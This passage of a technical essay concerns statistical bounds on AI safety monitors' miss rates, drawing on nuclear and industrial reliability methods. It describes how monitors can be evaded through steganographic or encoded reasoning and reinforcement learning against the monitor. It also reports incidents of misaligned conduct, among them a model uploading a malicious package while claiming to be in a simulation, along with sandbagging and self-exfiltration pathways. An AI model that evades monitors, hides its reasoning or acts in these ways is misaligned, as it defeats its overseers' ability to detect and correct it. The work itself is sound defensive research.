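The sample size in this test is the number of classes. If each of the 20 classes has 100 attacks, the developer has 2,000 results but only 20 observations of how well the monitor detects attacks from an unfamiliar class. Even if it detects at least 80% of the attacks in every withheld class, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of classes in which it would detect less than 80% is 13.9%. This bound assumes that the 20 classes are a random sample of all classes, including those nobody has thought of. It is probably too low, because people tend to list the failures that are easiest to imagine and recognise.

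Related classes can also make the test too easy. A monitor tuned on agents that edit logs will probably recognise agents that delete them, so the developer should withhold whole families of failures. If the monitor is a language model, the developer can't be sure that withholding is complete, because the model may have read about the class in its training data. The developer can still measure performance on classes missing from the monitor's instructions and tuning, but a failure that no text has described may be harder to detect.

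A withheld-class test is therefore better at refuting a claim than at establishing one. A detection rate of 61% disproves the claim that the monitor detects 95% of whatever failures occur. The test can also show that one design generalises better than another. For example, a general instruction to flag anything the user would object to might score higher than a detailed list on withheld classes and lower on familiar ones. A high score supports the limited claim that the monitor generalises among the kinds of failure people have thought of.

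### When can a detector learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

A related problem is out-of-distribution detection, in which a detector learns from examples of known classes and must then recognise inputs that belong to none of them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) analyses this problem within probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory of when a learner can reach a small error with high probability given enough examples. The paper proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn the task.

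Suppose, for example, that the training data contain only ordinary agent sessions, none of which contact an outside server. In one possible future, such contact means that an agent is stealing data, while in another it is harmless because the company has adopted a new cloud tool. The training data are identical in both futures, so a detector that has only those data must treat such contact the same way in both and will be wrong in one.

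Fang also finds conditions under which the task is learnable, and argues that some of the assumptions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several of the negative results positive by replacing uniform learnability with non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single number of training examples that is enough in every case the theory allows, while non-uniform learnability lets the number vary from case to case. But a developer usually can't tell which case it faces, so it may not know whether it needs 1,000 examples or a million.

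An AI monitor may still catch unfamiliar failures despite these theorems, because a language model doesn't rely only on a sample of ordinary sessions. It has also learned from human writing what theft and deception look like. But the developer has to state which assumption connects familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. One such assumption is that harmful actions of any kind will look harmful to the model, which a withheld-class test can partly test.

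Detecting unusual behavior is also different from detecting harm. A detector that flags everything unusual will flag every new tool and project, and it may miss an agent that weakens a safety test without doing anything unusual.

### Can a developer argue without a list?

Some arguments concern what an agent can do, whatever its methods or motives. An agent with no route to an outside network can't send files there, even if nobody foresaw why it would try. The argument works only while the barrier holds, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that a model may get through one.

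Schulz's two-part case is a similar argument about the model's chain of thought instead of its access. If the model can't do serious harm without a chain of thought, and a monitor would detect the harmful reasoning in it, the developer doesn't need to know how the model would cause the harm. The chain of thought can leave out some of what the model computes, as long as it includes the reasoning the harm depends on in a form the monitor can recognise.

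The claim that harm requires written reasoning has a basis in how current models work. A transformer, the standard design for language models, performs a fixed number of sequential computing steps per token. For a longer sequence of reasoning, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Schulz cites Emmons and colleagues, who found that current models' written reasoning faithfully reflects their steps when a task is too hard to solve without writing them down. When a model could solve the task without writing out its steps, the text may be a rationalisation.

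To test this claim, a developer runs its usual tests of dangerous capabilities while preventing the model from reasoning in writing. If the developer blocks only the dedicated reasoning section, the model can reason in its answer instead, which makes it look more capable than it is without written reasoning. Underestimating the model is more dangerous. A test might do so if it doesn't allow meaningless filler tokens, which help some models by providing extra positions for hidden computation, or if the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Even if the test is sound, zero successes in 100 independent attempts is compatible with a success rate of 3%.

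The test is even harder to run on agents because, over a long task, they can store intermediate results in code comments, file names or messages to other agents. The developer must either prevent this during the test or have the monitor read all those places in deployment. The claim could fail entirely for a different kind of model. Schulz describes small-scale designs that feed internal numerical states back into the model instead of text, so long reasoning would leave no text to read.

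The claim that a monitor would detect the harmful reasoning could be false even if the text looks normal. Schulz distinguishes three forms of encoded reasoning. In linguistic drift, the model develops its own vocabulary. In steganography, it hides a message in ordinary text, such as through its choice of synonyms. In alien reasoning, it uses concepts that people don't have. Schulz believes these three are exhaustive, so this part of the safety case still depends on a list, though a much shorter one than a list of failures.

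A better test, which doesn't depend on that list, is to give the model more and more help in hiding its reasoning and see how much it needs to evade the monitor. Emmons and colleagues started by explaining the monitoring to the model. They then gave it evasion strategies and an unmonitored space for planning, and went on to use automated red-teaming and finally reinforcement learning against the monitor. Specific plans worked some of the time. Automated red-teaming found better strategies than people did, and enough reinforcement learning defeated the monitor completely.

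For a control argument, Schulz would count the claim as false if any prompt lets the model evade the monitor, because a deployed model may come across a description of the technique, such as a research paper. Reinforcement learning is harder to judge because the developer would have to show that ordinary training put much less pressure on the model to hide its reasoning than the experiment did. Schulz regards that comparison as an open problem. Sandbagging is a risk in this test too.

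Paraphrasing provides a further check. After training the model normally, the developer has a second model reword each chain of thought before the first model continues from it. If the first model was relying on a hidden message and the rewording scrambles it, performance should drop. An unchanged score gives some confidence that the model wasn't relying on one, but not proof, because models trained to get hidden messages past a paraphraser have succeeded.

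In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths during a cybersecurity evaluation to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It repeatedly stated in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the model was on the real internet, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. It still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious. The reasoning was not encoded, but a monitor that accepted the stated belief might have dismissed the attack as an exercise. Schulz's case therefore needs a monitor that flags a harmful plan whatever excuse the model gives.

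The case also needs a list of harms, since Schulz's worked example covers only self-exfiltration. Listing harms is still an improvement on listing every way they could happen, because there are far fewer catastrophic outcomes than ways of reaching them. But the monitor still has to detect unfamiliar kinds of harmful reasoning. That may not remain possible, since there is evidence that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

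### Searching for failures that nobody has described

A developer can also reduce *u* by finding new classes of failure and adding them to the list. This requires a signal that doesn't depend on knowing the failure in advance. Anthropic's self-assessment method, for example, uses the model's judgments of its own conversations.

OpenAI has used its users' reactions to look for unknown misalignments. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. The judges then check whether the assistant did anything to cause it, and group the problems they find by theme. Conversations in which the mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

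Some of the failures would have been hard to list in advance. In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the assistant's code deleted entire rows of data. In another, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours. The judges also flagged an assistant that ended eight messages in a row with the same unnecessary question.

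"Twice as likely" is useful for directing a search, but it implies a low catch rate. Suppose the user's mood gets worse in 5% of conversations. If those are twice as likely as others to contain a violation, they account for only about 10% of all conversations with violations, and finding the other 90% would require a different signal.

The method also requires a user who notices something, at least unconsciously. A successful deception may leave the user happy, and an agent working unattended has no user present to notice a problem. One of Sheahan's cases, a suspected romance scam, was found only because the user's messages mentioned distress, and Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

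OpenAI confirmed that the judges could reproduce known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone. More capable judges also agreed better with human experts on a test set. Both results suggest that the judges detect real problems, but neither measures how many unknown ones they miss. The search is worth including in a safety case as evidence that OpenAI looks for unlisted failures and finds some, but it does not provide a value for *d_U*.

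### Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report makes an explicit claim about what its list leaves out. It names eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

- holding back effort across safety research;
- undermining particular safety projects;
- planting backdoors in code for later models to use;
- poisoning later models' training data;
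- copying itself out of the company;
- running inside the company without authorisation;
- undermining research at other AI developers;
- undermining decisions in major governments.

Claim 7 of the report is that the risk from all other pathways is low, because the threat modelling is sufficient. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary on the report, finds this argument unsatisfying. On its reading, the argument is that Anthropic tried its best to think of pathways, and these are the ones it thought of. That effort doesn't show how much the company might have missed.

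The claim is more plausible than a similar claim about failure classes would be. The pathways are broad, so a new trick for stealing the model's weights would still count as the model copying itself out. Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If so, a model following an unlisted pathway would probably leave evidence too. But someone would still have to recognise that evidence, and that again depends on how well the company's monitors and tests handle unfamiliar behaviour.

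Anthropic has changed the list several times. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes nine "representative" pathways in the company's pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's February 2026 report had eight and its April update on Mythos Preview had six, each with a further section for other pathways. The changes don't prove that any version was incomplete, because the documents cover different models and a shorter list may combine some entries. It would help to know why Anthropic added or removed each entry, because a pathway added after an incident would be evidence of an earlier gap.

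Recent cybersecurity incidents show that a risk report can be organized in a way that misses where the next surprise comes from. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited these incidents. Yet ai.rud.is points out that offensive hacking has no chapter or risk rating of its own in the August report, although it prompted most of the changes. The incidents do not establish a ninth pathway, since none led to a catastrophe and hacking could be a step in several of the existing eight.

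Anthropic had made an even broader claim in April, when it concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". It argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disputes that the evidence supports this, though it thinks, on prior grounds, that models at this level are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The conclusion could therefore be right even if the assessment is weak, but Anthropic would then have to defend those prior grounds instead of citing the assessment.

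The same update also has an example of how to correct an overbroad claim. Three days after publication, Anthropic limited a statement about its ability to fix alignment failures to failures like those it had already identified.

Claim 7 could become testable in a similar way. Anthropic could fix the eight pathways and their definitions, then have people outside the team that wrote them classify every later serious incident and near miss. If the next 30 independent cases all fitted a listed pathway, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such cases outside the list would be 9.5%. Near misses are an imperfect guide to catastrophes, and the sample would still omit cases that nobody detects. But a single incident could refute a claim such as "all 30 serious cases since July fitted a pathway we had already listed".

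## What makes a bound on missed failures conservative?

If a monitor catches all 300 planted attacks in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 1%, provided that the attacks resemble real failures, the tests are independent and the labels are right. The remaining 5% covers only bad luck in the choice of test cases. Because one of those assumptions may also be false, a developer should be less than 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%. A conservative bound has to allow for this extra doubt.

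### Claiming less than the evidence suggests

Engineers often allow for such doubt informally, by claiming less than they believe. For example, when Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was being licensed in the early 1990s, the software that shuts down the reactor was originally required to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that some of the reasoning then went roughly like this: we are fairly confident of one in 10,000, so if we claim only one in 1,000, we can treat that number as true.

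They worked out how much confidence this reasoning needs. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree 1−*x* that a monitor's miss rate is below *y*. In the worst case compatible with that belief, the miss rate is *y* if the assessor is right and 100% if the assessor is wrong. The probability that the monitor misses the next failure is then at most

$$(1-x)\cdot y + x\cdot 1 = x+y-xy$$

An assessor who believes in a bound of 0.0001 can claim 0.001 only if the doubt *x* is at most 0.0009/0.9999, which means about 99.91% confidence in that belief. The claimed bound can never be smaller than either *x* or *y*, so the tenfold margin between the two figures helps little unless the doubt is also below one in a thousand.

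If a developer is 95% confident that its monitor's miss rate, *y*, is below 1%, the worst-case probability that the monitor will miss the next failure is 5.95%. If thousands more tests of the same kind lower *y* to 0.1% but leave a 5% doubt about whether the attacks are realistic, the bound only falls to 5.1%. Checking the labels or building more realistic attacks would probably help more than further testing. To reach a bound of 1% with *y* at 0.1%, the developer would need 99.1% confidence.

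### Choosing the worst prior

The result above uses only what the assessor believed before testing. Bishop and colleagues also showed how to update it with test results, a method now called conservative Bayesian inference.

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of possible miss rates. Few people can defend that much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 1%". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The assessor updates all of them on the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

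For a clean test, the worst prior turns out to have just two possible miss rates: *y*, with probability 1−*x*, and some higher rate *z*, with probability *x*. The chance that the miss rate is *y* and the monitor passes all *n* tests is *a* = (1−*x*)(1−*y*)^*n*. The corresponding chance for *z* is *b* = *x*(1−*z*)^*n*. After *n* clean tests, the probability of missing the next failure is the average of the two rates, weighted by these chances:

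$$\frac{a\,y+b\,z}{a+b}$$

The assessor then looks for the *z* that makes this as large as possible. That value is high enough to do substantial harm but low enough that the monitor could have passed all *n* tests by luck. It can't be 100%, because a monitor that misses everything would have failed the first test, and it can't be barely above *y*, because that rate would do little harm.

With 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, the bound before any tests is 10.9%. After ten clean tests, the bound is about 1.4% and the worst *z* is near 10%. After 100 clean tests, the bound is 1.04% and the worst *z* is near 2%. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, with 99% confidence in a failure probability of 0.0005, 50 clean tests lower the bound from about 0.0105 to 0.00057.

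The bound falls this quickly because the assessor started with a strong belief. The evidence for that belief must come from outside these tests, perhaps from a closely related monitor, or the developer will count the same evidence twice. No number of clean tests can push the bound below *y*, because the worst prior puts all the favourable probability at *y*. To claim 0.5%, an assessor must defend a further belief about miss rates below 1%.

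Real monitors usually miss something, so the method also has to handle failed tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a more general version that allows failed tests and lets the assessor give probabilities for any number of ranges. In their comparison, an ordinary analysis that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 clean tests to give a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. An assessor who commits only to the probabilities of three ranges, taken from the same prior, needs up to 46,861. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

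If an assessor divides the possible miss rates into only two ranges, a single missed attack reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, however many attacks the monitor caught. This happens because two ranges allow a prior under which the monitor is either perfect or almost useless, and the miss rules out a perfect monitor. To avoid this result, the assessor has to state in advance how likely the monitor is to be good but imperfect.

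### When the tests may all be alike

These calculations still assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replace that assumption with a stated degree of doubt. Their model has two unknowns: the miss rate *p* and the probability *λ* that one miss follows another. The probability of *n* clean tests is

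$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

If *λ* equals *p*, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1−*p*)^*n*. If *λ* is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, and the probability of a clean run of any length is 1−*p*. A monitor that misses 10% of failures would then pass a million tests with 90% probability.

The assessor might, for example, put the chance of positive correlation between tests at 5%. The method assigns that 5% to the miss rates where it lowers confidence the most. In Salako and Zhao's nuclear example, confidence at first rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero as more clean tests come in. Doubt about negative correlation has no visible effect.

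Passing more tests can reduce confidence in a monitor. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a developer gives 95% probability to its tests being independent and its monitor missing 0.5% of failures, and 5% to the tests all being alike and the monitor missing 10%. After 300 tests without a miss, the probability of the first view falls to 82%, and after 1,000 it falls to 12%. This happens because a monitor that misses 0.5% of failures has only a 0.7% chance of catching 1,000 independent attacks in a row, while one that misses 10% has a 90% chance of passing every test if the tests all repeat the same attack.

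At that point the developer should examine the tests instead of adding to them. It could look for near-duplicates, or for missed attacks wrongly labelled as caught. If it can rule out positive correlation, further clean tests raise confidence again. The model only describes dependence between consecutive tests, so its figures don't apply directly to 300 attacks written from ten templates, but it is reasonable to suspect positive correlation there too.

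### Two monitors that miss the same failures

Adding a second monitor seems an obvious way to reduce misses. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of failures, and a flag from either one is enough. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of failures. If they miss exactly the same ones, the second monitor adds nothing and the figure stays at 10%. As *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) sets out for two redundant components, the general formula is

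$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

where *p_A* and *p_B* are the two miss rates and the covariance measures how far the misses coincide.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, explain that the covariance is usually positive because some cases are harder than others for any system. Even if two teams build their monitors without communicating, both monitors might miss sabotage that looks like a routine edit.

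A common-cause factor gives values between the two extremes. Let *c* be the share of failures that defeat both monitors for a shared reason, such as a log that omits the relevant step, and suppose that all other misses are independent. If each monitor still misses 10% overall, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = c+(1-c)\left(\frac{0.1-c}{1-c}\right)^2$$

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both monitors miss | Correlation between misses |
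|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.09 |
| 3% | 3.5% | 0.28 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 1 |

A common cause that affects only 3% of failures more than triples the combined miss rate.

The effect reverses when both monitors must flag a failure before a person sees it, as in a pipeline where each layer forwards only what it flags. If each of two layers flags 90% of failures, the pipeline forwards 81% when their misses are independent and 90% when their misses coincide. The worst case is 80%, when the layers never miss the same failure. If misses are positively correlated, assuming independence is therefore conservative for a pipeline but optimistic when a flag from either monitor is enough.

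Developers can often avoid the question by testing the pair as a single system. Littlewood and Povyakalo suspect that estimating the covariance is as hard as estimating the combined failure rate directly. Direct estimation is infeasible for very high reliability but practical for a rate of a few percent. Suppose a developer runs both monitors on the same 300 independent attacks, and each misses 30. If the monitors fail independently, the expected number of attacks missed by both is three. Even if the developer finds exactly three, the 95% upper bound on the combined miss rate is about 2.6%, so the data do not yet support a claim of 1%.

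Engineers sometimes test for independence before multiplying miss rates. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) does this for the two perception channels of a driverless freight train, using a statistical test on the parts of the image that each channel relied on. A developer could run a similar test on its monitors, but with only a few joint misses, the test could easily fail to detect a real dependence.

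For a control argument, none of these averages is enough, because an agent could choose an attack that gets past both monitors.

### Do AI monitors make the same mistakes?

Most of the evidence on this comes from AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, choose the better of two responses. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. After the usual correction for correlated data, the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

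More capable judges made fewer errors, but their errors were more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two monitors that each miss 10% of failures would both miss 2.9% of failures if their errors had a correlation of 0.21, and 6.0% if the correlation were 0.56.

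A shared base model probably makes errors more correlated. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of one model that differed only in the random seed, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models with the same developer or base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers.

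Buying a second monitor from another company may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' data, frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Shared training data or a shared lack of information about certain conventions could explain this, but neither study identifies the cause.

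Mixing strong and weak models looks more promising. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the independent evidence. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different providers. A weak second monitor might likewise catch some failures that a strong one misses, but also raise more false alarms.

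All these experiments measured grading, and a monitor's misses may follow a different pattern. Two monitors that read different material, such as the agent's actions and its chain of thought, may share fewer blind spots than two judges that read the same answers. The developer needs attacks with known labels to test this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that error bounds based only on how often models agree fail when the models share errors. If two monitors both pass a harmful transcript, they agree, so a bound based on agreement doesn't count the miss.

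### A second layer that might never miss

In one arrangement, multiplication is valid without any assumption about how misses coincide. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) had in mind Sizewell B, where a much simpler hard-wired system backs up some 100,000 lines of shutdown software. Nobody would claim that the software is free of faults, but the backup might be.

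They call such a backup "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never fail, however long it runs, and *p_B* is now the probability that it is imperfect. Applied to monitoring, the proof is short. The two layers can both miss a failure only if the fallible layer misses it and the backup is imperfect. Assume the worst, that an imperfect backup misses everything the fallible layer misses. Whether the backup is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so learning that it is imperfect doesn't change the chance that the fallible layer will miss this particular failure. Therefore

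$$P(\text{both miss}) \le p_A\,p_B$$

This step would not work with two fallible monitors. If one misses a failure, that is evidence that the failure is hard to spot, so the other is more likely to miss it too.

Assessors may still worry about a fault that affects both layers. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for such a fault and assume that it always makes the system fail. In their example, *C* is one in 100,000, the fallible layer fails once in 1,000 demands, and the backup has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect. The total is about two in 100,000, half of it from *C*.

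A current AI monitor can't serve as the possibly perfect layer. One observed miss disproves perfection, and both versions of the offline monitor that Anthropic tested missed attacks. An observed miss makes *p_B* equal to 1, so the bound is the other layer's miss rate. Even an AI monitor with no observed misses would be a poor candidate, because the claim requires a reason to expect perfection, such as a very simple design or a formal proof. Nobody can prove what a large language model will flag in every possible transcript.

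A simple rule might qualify, such as blocking every connection from an agent's test environment to an address outside a fixed list. Engineers could check every line of a short program that implements the rule, or prove that the program enforces it. Littlewood and Rushby also suggest generating such programs automatically from a formal statement of the rule.

But a proof covers only the rule as written. A rule against connections to unlisted addresses doesn't stop an agent from sending stolen files through an address on the list. Suppose that 80% of thefts would break the rule, that the program has a 5% chance of being imperfect, and that an AI monitor misses 10% of thefts whether or not they break the rule. The two layers together then miss up to 0.8 × 5% × 10% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.4%. Thefts that the rule doesn't forbid account for 2 percentage points of that.

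The same problem occurred in aviation on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, when a monitor treated very fast rolling as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, because it had stalled. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. It worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor indicator of the fault they wanted to detect. The case also shows that an automatic response to a false alarm can itself be dangerous.

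The layers must also not share equipment. If one setting can switch off both the rule and the AI monitor, the developer has to count that setting as a common cause of failure. At Anthropic, one setting switched off both the blocking and the logging for contractors' traffic.

Finally, a developer won't know either probability exactly. Littlewood and Povyakalo's advice is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that the AI monitor misses less than 10% of the failures that the rule covers, and 90% confident that the rule's probability of imperfection is below 5%, they can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 0.5%. Evidence about imperfection can come from the record of similar programs built in the same way, as in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018). The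 paper points out that even a long record without failures can't prove that those programs were perfect.

### Are worst-case bounds too weak to use?

Some worst-case results are useless for making decisions. Bishop and colleagues say this of their own bound when it is used without test results. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe an assessor who is 95% confident in each of two figures, a 0.00001 probability that the fallible layer fails and a 0.01 probability that the backup is imperfect. The worst-case probability of system failure is still about 5%, because the assessor's doubts about the two figures might coincide.

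*Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) gives a starker example, a pressure tank that must meet a failure target of one in 10,000. If the tank's parts fail independently, the probability that it meets the target is between 96.9% and 100%. Without any assumption about dependence, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

A range that wide at least shows that the claim depends almost entirely on how the failures are related, so the developer needs evidence about that relationship. Salako and Muhammad similarly consider it misguided to dismiss worst-case results of zero as too conservative, because the zero shows which unfavourable possibilities the evidence has not excluded.

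A little more knowledge can also tighten a bound considerably. For the AI monitor and the rule above, with 95% and 90% confidence respectively, Littlewood and Povyakalo's method gives a worst-case probability of about 6% that both layers miss the next failure that the rule covers. The figure falls to 1.45% if the assessor can also justify certainty that the monitor misses no more than 30% of failures and that the rule's probability of imperfection is no more than 50%.

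The weak bound is sometimes enough. If a safety case needs a combined miss rate below 15%, two monitors that each miss 10% of failures meet the target even if all their misses coincide, so the developer doesn't need to address whether their misses are correlated.

### Can a conservative bound be optimistic?

A more serious objection, raised by Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, is that a pessimistic prior can lead to an optimistic conclusion. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a monitor never misses a failure and, to be cautious, assumes that it otherwise misses every one. Before testing, the probability of a miss is 50%, but as soon as the monitor catches one failure, the assessor must conclude that it is perfect. Under the milder assumption that a faulty monitor misses 10% of failures, the probability of a miss starts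 at 5% and is still 2.6% after ten catches.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by choosing the worst prior after taking the test results into account. But that prior is the worst only for one claim, so Salako and Muhammad call this conservatism "relative, not absolute". If a developer finds the worst prior for the claim that its monitor will catch the next failure, it can't reuse that prior to claim that the monitor will probably catch the next 100. It has to repeat the calculation for the new claim.

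No choice of prior can correct for a test that leaves out a kind of failure the monitor always misses. A developer that measures a 1% miss rate on such a test could report a seemingly cautious 2% when the true rate is far higher.

Salako and Zhao propose loosening one doubtful assumption at a time. The assessor replaces the model with a slightly more general one that includes the original as a special case, and checks how much confidence falls. If confidence hardly changes, the assumption was harmless. If it falls from 95% to 12%, as in the example with 1,000 clean tests, the developer has to justify that assumption with evidence. The check works only for assumptions that somebody thinks to question, which is a good reason to let a critic choose them.

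## What do other safety-regulated industries allow such a claim to say?

Companies that run reactors, refineries, cars and aircraft also depend on systems too complex to test completely. Their regulators and standards bodies have had decades to decide how large a safety claim the evidence can support. For example, nuclear regulators cap the reliability figure a company may claim, while aviation authorities accept no such figure for software.

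### Nuclear power: a cap on the claim

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as pressure leaves its safe range. Engineers express its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't act when it should. A monitor's miss rate is the same kind of figure, where each failure by the AI counts as one demand.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain. Under its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a company can normally claim a failure probability no lower than about 0.3 for a computer-based system. To claim a lower probability, the company must provide a robust justification, and the limit then depends on how important the system is to safety.

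| Class of system | Claim that inspectors initially accept | Best claim the class allows |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (most important) | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 |
| Class 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Class 3 (least important) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

A 1% miss rate, which sounds ambitious for an AI monitor, is the best claim that ONR allows for the least important class.

The justification has two parts, and both must be sound. The company must show "production excellence", meaning that the makers followed good practice at every stage from specification to installation. A team independent of the supplier must also examine the finished system, including its source code where the company can reasonably obtain it. Test statistics can support the case, but ONR does not want the case to rest mainly on them.

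Under the guide, a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 needs about 46,000 tests without a failure, which is what the zero-event formula gives at 99% confidence. At 50% confidence, about 7,000 tests are enough. ONR accepts 50% figures as best estimates in risk models of a whole plant, but expects 95–99% confidence when a company justifies the system itself. For an AI monitor that has completed 300 tests without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.23% at 50% confidence and 1.5% at 99%.

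The tests must have the same mix of demands as real use, and each must start with the system in the same state. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) objects to the whole approach, arguing that software failures don't occur randomly and so the statistics of hardware failure don't apply to them. Software doesn't wear out, and a program with a fault will fail every time it meets the same inputs in the same state. ONR agrees that software faults are systematic and that the inputs determine when they cause a failure. The usual defence of the statistics is that the inputs arrive at random, so the failures do too. That is plausible when the demand comes from a burst pipe, but much less so when it comes from an AI that can choose its actions with the monitor in mind.

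If the independent checks reveal a significant number of faults, ONR also requires the company to correct them, re-examine how it built the system, look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. After a monitor missed an attack, a developer following this rule would ask which step in designing the monitor had allowed the miss, instead of only adjusting the prompt.

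### Nuclear rules on combining systems

Sizewell B's protection had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. The typical argument multiplied a failure probability of one in 1,000 for the software by one in 10,000 for the backup, and relied on the backup being simple hardware. Despite much research, ONR considers it an open question whether two complex computer systems can be independent enough to multiply their failure probabilities. It therefore expects the second system to be simple and hardware-based when a plant needs a failure probability below one in 10,000. It may accept two different computer systems as a special case, after an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail.

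The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out the common position of eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries. It forbids companies to build one strong claim from several weak systems. For example, a company may not use four systems that each fail once in ten demands in place of one that fails once in 10,000. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) normally allows a company to claim only about one failure in ten demands for a group of low-integrity systems combined. By that standard, a developer with four monitors that each miss 10% of failures could claim a combined miss rate of about 10%, rather than 0.01%.

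US nuclear plant operators have more ways to rule out a shared software failure. They can use diversity within the system, testing or defensive measures, according to a draft guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body (NEI, 2021).

Two of ONR's rules on fault detection apply almost directly to monitors. Inspectors should reject any claim that a complex system detects 100% of its own faults. And if a fault doesn't reveal itself, the company must assume that it exists until the next test that would reveal it. A developer that checks once a month that its monitor is receiving traffic could not, between checks, count the monitor as working just because nobody had reported an outage. Anthropic's contractor classifiers were off for eleven months, and a check designed to reveal that fault would have limited the gap to the time between checks.

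### Industrial control: coverage of a list

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in settings such as refineries and factories, defines a measure called diagnostic coverage. It is the share of dangerous failures, weighted by how often they occur, that a device's automatic self-tests detect.

IEC (1999), the final draft of the standard's hardware part, describes the calculation. Engineers list every way in which each component can fail and decide whether each failure would be safe or dangerous. They then estimate how often each dangerous failure occurs, *λ_D*, and how much of that rate the diagnostics detect, *λ_DD*. Adding up over the whole list gives

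$$DC = \frac{\sum \lambda_{DD}}{\sum \lambda_D}$$

The 2010 edition, *BS EN 61508-2:2010* (2010), keeps this annex as a mandatory part of the standard.

The example below uses a shutdown valve, which stops the flow in a pipe during an emergency. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university course text, lists four ways such a valve can fail: not closing, closing late, leaking when closed, and closing when it should stay open. In this example the last is a safe failure, because it only interrupts production. The rates and detection shares are invented.

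| Dangerous failure | Failures per billion hours | Share detected | Detected failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to close | 600 | 95% | 570 |
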